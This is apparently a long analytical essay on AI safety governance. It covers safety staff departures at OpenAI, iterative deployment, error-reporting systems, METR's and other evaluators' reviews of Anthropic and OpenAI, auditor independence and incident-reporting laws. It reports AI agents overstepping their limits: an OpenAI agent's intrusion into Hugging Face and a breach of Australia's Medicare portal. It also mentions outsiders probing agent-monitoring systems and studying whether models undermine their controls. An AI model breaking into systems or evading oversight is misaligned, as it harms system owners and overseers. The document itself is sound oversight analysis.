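A better pledge would state the amount, the dates and what counts as safety work, and would require someone other than the chief executive to tell the board whether the company had kept it. The board could also approve the safety research budget directly, as it should the internal audit budget. Neither measure would guarantee useful research, and reserving a fixed share of scarce computing power could waste it on weak projects. But the safety team would no longer have to ask for resources from the people it might need to criticise.

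Other safety leaders left OpenAI after the team's leaders did. Gizmodo lists Miles Brundage, who led work on readiness for artificial general intelligence and left in October 2024, Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health and left a year later, and Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems. They may have had unrelated reasons for leaving, but frequent departures still weaken a safety function. A new head has to learn which earlier warnings the company closed and why, and has had less time to build the standing needed to oppose a launch.

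### Does trial and error guarantee failures?

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, doesn't think the main problem is a missing rule. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that the company had succeeded by trial and error, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

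Robinson calls his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but says that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

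OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. In a 2025 statement quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company reasoned that AI improves in a series of steps rather than one sudden leap, so the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It also argued that releasing models early gives society time to adapt. Brundage objected that the statement favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

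Whether trial and error is acceptable depends on how fast a company learns compared with how fast the possible harm grows. Suppose the first launch has a 10% chance of a serious failure. Each later launch is 20% less likely to fail than the one before, but a failure would do 50% more harm. The expected harm then grows by 20% with each launch, since 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. After twelve more launches, the chance of failure is below 1%, but the expected harm is about nine times the first launch's. Staff would see failures becoming rarer and could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the company was getting safer.

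If faster learning halved the chance of failure each time, the expected harm would shrink and OpenAI's approach would look sensible. Nobody has good estimates of either rate. Robinson's argument is strongest for harms that a company can't undo, because the company can't use what it learns from a failure if there is no next attempt.

The nuclear comparison is imperfect because nuclear engineers understand reactors much better than anyone understands a large AI model, and their industry also learned from accidents such as Three Mile Island. Backup layers help only if they fail independently. Three barriers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail only once in a thousand attempts, but if one flaw opens all three, the figure is closer to one in ten. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the Hugging Face intrusion.

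OpenAI's spokesperson told Robinson that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure that its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. The first three measures are sensible, but they are repairs after a failure, which is the pattern Robinson describes. The fourth would answer him if OpenAI explained how it can tell in advance what it will be able to manage safely.

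Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes Robinson as one of a growing number of AI company employees who have raised such alarms. A week after the essay appeared, he told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI. If he is right, better escalation rules will help only when staff believe they can use them without suffering for it.

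### What hospitals and airlines have learned about reporting errors

In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. Over six months, trained investigators reviewed patients' charts and asked staff about errors, while Edmondson surveyed the staff about their teams and managers. Units whose nurses rated their managers and working relationships more highly had more detected errors, although she had expected better-led teams to make fewer mistakes. Rates of detected errors across the units ranged from about 2 to 24 per 1,000 patient-days.

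Edmondson suspected that good teams were more willing to talk about errors, not more likely to make them. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor her hypothesis then observed the units and interviewed their staff. His ranking of the units by openness closely matched their ranking by detected errors. Nurses in some units said that mistakes were normal and that people needed to discuss them, while nurses in others feared blame.

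Eight units make a very small sample, and the study couldn't measure errors that nobody detected. Some of the open units may also have made more mistakes. But the result shows why counts of reported problems are hard to interpret. If one team makes 100 errors and reports half of them, while another makes 200 and reports a tenth, managers see 50 errors from the first and 20 from the second. A bonus for having few reported incidents would go to the second team, even though it made twice as many errors.

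The same caution applies to the quarterly safety reports that directors receive under California's SB 53. A rise in employee reports could mean that the company has become more dangerous or that its staff have become more willing to speak. Directors could better tell which if they also knew how many problems outsiders or monitoring software had found before any employee reported them.

Aviation built an industry-wide reporting system. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner approaching Washington misunderstood when they could safely descend, and the plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines.

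The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration, which could punish them. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

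It is hard to say how many accidents the aviation reporting system has prevented, because aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same period. Because the reports are voluntary, they can't show how common a problem is, but they are useful for revealing hazards that somebody can then investigate. NASA set up a similar channel for its own staff only in 1987, after the Challenger disaster.

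An AI company could copy part of this by promising not to discipline anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake of their own. OpenAI's on-call staff would then have less to fear from revisiting a bad decision. The promise would need clear limits so that the company could still punish someone who deliberately leaked a model. An industry-wide system would be harder to build, because AI companies keep more secrets from each other than airlines do and no regulator can offer their staff the same protection. But without one, a company whose agents escape from a test may warn only its own engineers, as United warned only its own pilots.

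### Secrecy between teams, and what companies have adopted

Internal auditors would face the same secrecy that keeps other staff uninformed. To check whether a safeguard works, they may need to see model weights, unreleased research or a list of known weaknesses, and each extra person with access makes a leak more likely. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access, restricting the most sensitive material to a secure environment, and limiting how much auditors can see and for how long. These limits are reasonable if the board approves them, because managers who decide what their own auditors may see can use security as an excuse to hide a problem.

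Few companies seem to have tried any of this. When Schuett wrote, no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit unit, though he noted that they might have had one without saying so. Large technology companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft did have internal auditors, but according to *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, such auditors often neglect the risks that AI poses to society. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still found little evidence that anyone was checking AI companies' overall governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Most existing checks covered particular model capabilities or ordinary information security.

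The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage serious risks and reporting the results to the board or an equivalent body. Each company decides how to set up this role, so it could create an independent audit unit or give the task to a manager who already has several others.

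The New York Stock Exchange requires companies to have an internal audit function within a year of listing, but Nasdaq doesn't. Internal auditors usually concentrate on financial reporting. If a board wanted them to check whether safety alerts had led to pauses, or whether a research team had received the computers it was promised, it would have to put those questions in the audit plan.

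## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Unlike an internal auditor, who reports to the board but still works for the company, an outside evaluator has a different employer and can often publish its findings. Its warnings can therefore reach directors, regulators and the public without passing through the managers who want to release a model. But the company still decides what the evaluator may see, and usually which findings it must keep secret.

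METR, the nonprofit that helped study the Hugging Face intrusion, has the longest public record of such work at Anthropic. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of the company's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026.

### What an outsider can correct

People who have worked on a model for months tend to share assumptions about it. An outside evaluator may question those assumptions, and owns no company stock that could lose value if the answer delays a launch.

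Outsiders also find faults that staff have missed. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Later that year a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result.

An evaluator that works with several companies can compare them, which no company can do alone. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. In return, METR could disclose non-public information only with the companies' approval.

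Until recently, outsiders mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and nobody can learn this by testing the model.

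In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that evaluators often get limited model access, little information and little time, which makes their conclusions less reliable. An evaluator who knows only what the company chose to write down will probably leave out the same things the company did.

The right to publish matters just as much. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR didn't change its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

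A company's power to veto publication doesn't affect the reviews it lets through, but it makes the published reviews harder to interpret as a set. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, three of them unfavourable, and blocks two of those three. The public sees eight reviews, of which 88% are favourable, compared with 70% of all ten. If the evaluators may announce each veto, readers can guess that the two missing reviews were probably unfavourable, but not what they contained.

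### Three METR engagements

METR's terms have varied a good deal within a single year.

| | Review of Anthropic's February risk report | Investigation at OpenAI, published in August | Assessment at Anthropic, published in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research | The behaviour of AI agents, mostly on 7–13 July | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research |
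| Access | The report and some non-public material | Six days on site and more than a thousand unredacted transcripts | Eleven weeks at the company, about 15 interviews and internal data |
| Payment | METR's standard policy is to take none | None | None, but free use of Anthropic's models |
| Right to publish | METR published its original review and an updated one | The investigators could always describe their scope and terms | METR could publish its conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted evidence |
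| Redaction | No specific redactions for METR to comment on, though much of the evidence stayed private | OpenAI could remove any non-public information | Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and removed most of the key evidence |

### The February risk report

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR disagreed with the argument but not the conclusion, writing in a review published in May, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

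Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff about what the model could do. Only 16 people took part, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Even if all 16 had given the same reassuring answer, up to about 17% of a larger staff might have disagreed, at a 95% confidence level. METR also criticised the wording of the questions and the coarse answer options, and cited its own research showing that people judge such matters poorly. Anthropic also counted a missing answer as a "no" when it summarised the results.

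One miscounted answer matters little by itself, but this one favoured the company's conclusion. The people who checked the report before publication either missed the mistake or let it stand, and a reader with no stake in the conclusion found it.

METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had asked whether AI could take over research completely, but had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research well before then. Six months later, METR reported that this speed-up was already happening at Anthropic.

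METR accepted that the risk was very low because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one. The lack of reports is better evidence than NASA's run of safe flights was before Challenger, since a company that had automated a whole field of research would have trouble keeping that secret. But customers had the model before this evidence appeared, so if the risk had been high, METR's review would have come too late to stop the release.

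The review prompted corrections. METR expected Anthropic to amend the public report and published an updated review that accounted for the planned changes. It still recommended that readers use the original review, so that the company's first version would remain visible.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate, giving them much better access to raw evidence but a narrower subject. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. The company shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of its agents' work and let the investigators use its models heavily to analyse the data.

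A thousand transcripts are enough to find fairly rare behaviour. If one transcript in 500 shows a particular fault, a random sample of a thousand will include at least one example about 86% of the time. The calculation doesn't hold if the company selects the transcripts, so the investigators' ability to ask for specific data was valuable.

The terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. The three investigators therefore had no mandate to ask why staff let the tests continue in June or restarted them in July. They also didn't see OpenAI's technical report before it was published, and checking it was outside their task. They had not vouched for all of OpenAI's account, though a reader could easily assume they had because the two reports came out on the same day.

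OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. It agreed with the investigators on wording to tell readers where it had done so, and Wijk and colleagues state at the top of their report that, except where they say otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. These changes may have been harmless or even improvements, but emphasis affects what a busy reader remembers, and a note about redactions doesn't cover changes to it.

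### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The November assessment went further, with METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

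METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many tests. Scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

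The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores showed, which would make the later rise look steeper, or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

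Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. METR could publish those conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers go faster. Someone who cares only about safety could reasonably share this concern, since publishing a method that doubles the speed of research could make the race between developers more dangerous. A company would also want to hide such material for commercial reasons, and Anthropic listed its shares two weeks later.

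METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes the redactions a bigger problem for readers. Most readers could have accepted METR's summary of clear evidence, but when the evidence is ambiguous, they need to know how another expert would interpret it. Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the same material and publish only whether it agreed with METR, which would reveal almost nothing to a competitor.

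### What the August risk report left out

METR also compared its findings with what Anthropic had told the public in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but judged that Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration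 factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public wording accurately reflected its best guess. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, and the uncertainty in METR's later measurement was many times larger than that gap. The public version left out the doubt, much as the verdict "below threshold" in the invented example left out the twenty reruns. Here, though, the company's leaders had the fuller version, so the omission misinformed the public but not the people making the decision.

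The factor of 2 mattered because Anthropic's policy sets a threshold there. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She had not worked on the November assessment or seen the unredacted version, but from the published text she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR itself found it plausible that the July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold at the time.

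In the week METR published its reports, Anthropic had written in its filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR's reports, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. METR may have influenced that change, but Anthropic was already moving towards saying this, and the lawyers preparing its share listing had their own reasons to want a cautious statement.

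According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the August report but had not. The correction came instead from an arrangement between METR and the company's management, which the Trust is supposed to oversee.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with ongoing access similar to an employee's. In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to give a team of outsiders this kind of access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices.

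Anthropic can no longer veto this team's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The company says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

Anthropic also named SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, with less access and more limited rights to publish. It said it was in early talks with Hugging Face and others. Accenture earns money by helping other businesses use AI, so it has more reason than METR to stay on good terms with AI developers.

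Access alone doesn't produce a good evaluation. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat also matter.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman made a similar promise on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and plans a second assessment of the company's monitoring. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, will review the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception and similar faults. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI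 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

The fullest published terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff get six weeks from early December with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' unedited reasoning, a large number of transcripts and selected tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for anything else, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI covers computing and office space but pays no fee. It also approves each staff member, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

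OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove non-public information. Transluce is also not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. So it could not have told the public what it found about a model like the unreleased prototype that did most of the damage to Hugging Face.

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes directly to it. These terms benefit the committee more than the public, because they give its members a source of information that management can't edit.

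In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo adds that OpenAI may redact evidence but can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

The rules on information from staff are stricter. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule is reasonable because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong, and the company should have a chance to check it. But it also gives managers some influence over whether Apollo can publish what their staff say, and the company may not confirm an employee's criticism of those managers.

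According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), employees who aren't on an approved list can contact Apollo's assessors, but the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Assessors can also ask to speak to more people. After the October dismissals over contact with outsiders, staff may welcome a list of who is allowed to talk, but the list also lets OpenAI choose whom the assessors interview.

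Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. This is a serious gap because, before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, the clearest warning about flattery was reportedly in a Slack channel, while the testers' formal verdict was much vaguer.

Transluce says its access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access", so the pilot falls short of what Altman promised in September. OpenAI says that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The two have agreed on a broader assessment in early 2027, but the details aren't final.

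### How independent are the evaluators?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, too many ties to Anthropic and no authority that the company couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its people have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

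Gyges is right that METR lacks the legal authority of a bank supervisor. METR can only publish, and only for as long as the company lets it in. Expelling METR would probably embarrass Anthropic somewhat, but Anthropic could also let the arrangement lapse and cite security.

The evidence on bias is more favourable to METR. Within six months it told readers that one Anthropic report didn't support its own conclusion and that another understated a risk, and METR kept its access. It also had about $71 million in new funding commitments by August 2026, so it doesn't need the companies' money. But the companies still decide whether it gets access, and an evaluator that wants to be invited back may soften its language without noticing.

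The companies also have reasons to be cautious about outside evaluators. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed METR's computer systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a company that has read about the incidents will prefer evaluators to work on the company's own equipment, where it can also watch what they do.

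### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

There is good experimental evidence on how auditors behave when the companies they check choose and pay them, though it comes from factories. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many industrial plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and sent the results to the regulator. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose clients.

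The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, these auditors earned more if their reports were accurate. The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

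Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the legal limit for particles in the air. The repeated measurements showed that 59% did, so the auditors had caught at most about one violator in eight. Many of their readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some of them were auditing other plants under the old system at the same time, which suggests that the difference came more from the rules than from the auditors' character. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

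The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. AI evaluators work under some of the conditions that the new system introduced at the Gujarat plants, but not most of them.

| Feature in Gujarat | Do AI evaluators have it? |
|---|---|
| A random draw decides who audits whom | No. The companies choose their evaluators, and OpenAI approves Transluce's individual staff |
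| The money comes from a common pool | Partly. METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies, but no pool exists |
| Someone else repeats a sample of the measurements | Not routinely |
| Accurate auditors earn more | No |
| A regulator receives the results and can punish the plant | No. Findings go to the public and sometimes to the board |

METR refuses payment, which removes the most obvious temptation the Gujarat auditors faced. METR could still be tempted to please a company to keep its access, and only random assignment or a legal right of entry would remove that temptation.

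Developers could afford a common pool. A 0.1% levy on an illustrative combined revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, more than METR's recent commitments. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder because few organisations can do this work, and a draw among four or five would often pick one with a conflict of interest or the wrong skills.

An AI evaluator's work is also much harder to check than a pollution auditor's. An engineer can check the auditor's reading by measuring the chimney's emissions again. A second evaluator could rerun a test on the same model, but two honest experts may still disagree about whether AI is doubling the speed of research.

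### Audits required by law

Everything described so far is voluntary. Illinois has gone furthest towards a legal duty with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), from 1 January 2028 the law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls SB 315 the first state law to require such audits every year.

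Because the developer commissions the audit, it will choose and presumably pay the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. The law could therefore lead to audits that look independent but rarely uncover problems. A state agency could reduce this risk by drawing the auditor from an approved list, or by sending a second team to recheck a few audits each year. A compliance audit is also limited because a company can fully comply with a weak safety policy.

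The European code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. But Charnock and colleagues note that it doesn't specify what "appropriate" access means. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 after leaving OpenAI, has tried to fill such gaps. It defined four levels of assurance for audits and argued that a credible audit needs deep, secure access to non-public information.

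### Reporting incidents

An accident may need a response before the next scheduled audit. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. A first violation of that act carries a fine of up to $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

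A short deadline helps only after the company has noticed the incident and recognised what it is, which took OpenAI a week in the Hugging Face case. A law that sets the deadline from the date of discovery also gives a company little reason to look harder for incidents, unless the law separately requires adequate monitoring.

The definitions also leave gaps. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after someone steals a model or the developer loses control of one. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade the developer's controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that broke into another organisation's computers without hurting anyone might not qualify.

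In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay was at least 63 days, compared with the three days New York will allow.

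That comparison isn't quite fair to OpenAI, because a legal deadline would have run from the day the company understood what had happened. Neither state's law is likely to have helped Australia, because developers send their reports to state officials, who have no general duty to pass them on to a foreign government.

An embedded evaluator might not have helped either. If Transluce's staff had found the breach under their current terms, they could have taken it to the Safety and Security Committee, but OpenAI could have asked them to leave it out of their public report on the grounds that it was non-public information. A simpler rule would require a developer that learns its agents have entered a system without permission to tell the system's owner within a few days. OpenAI did this with Hugging Face, which it contacted on the day it found the stolen credentials.
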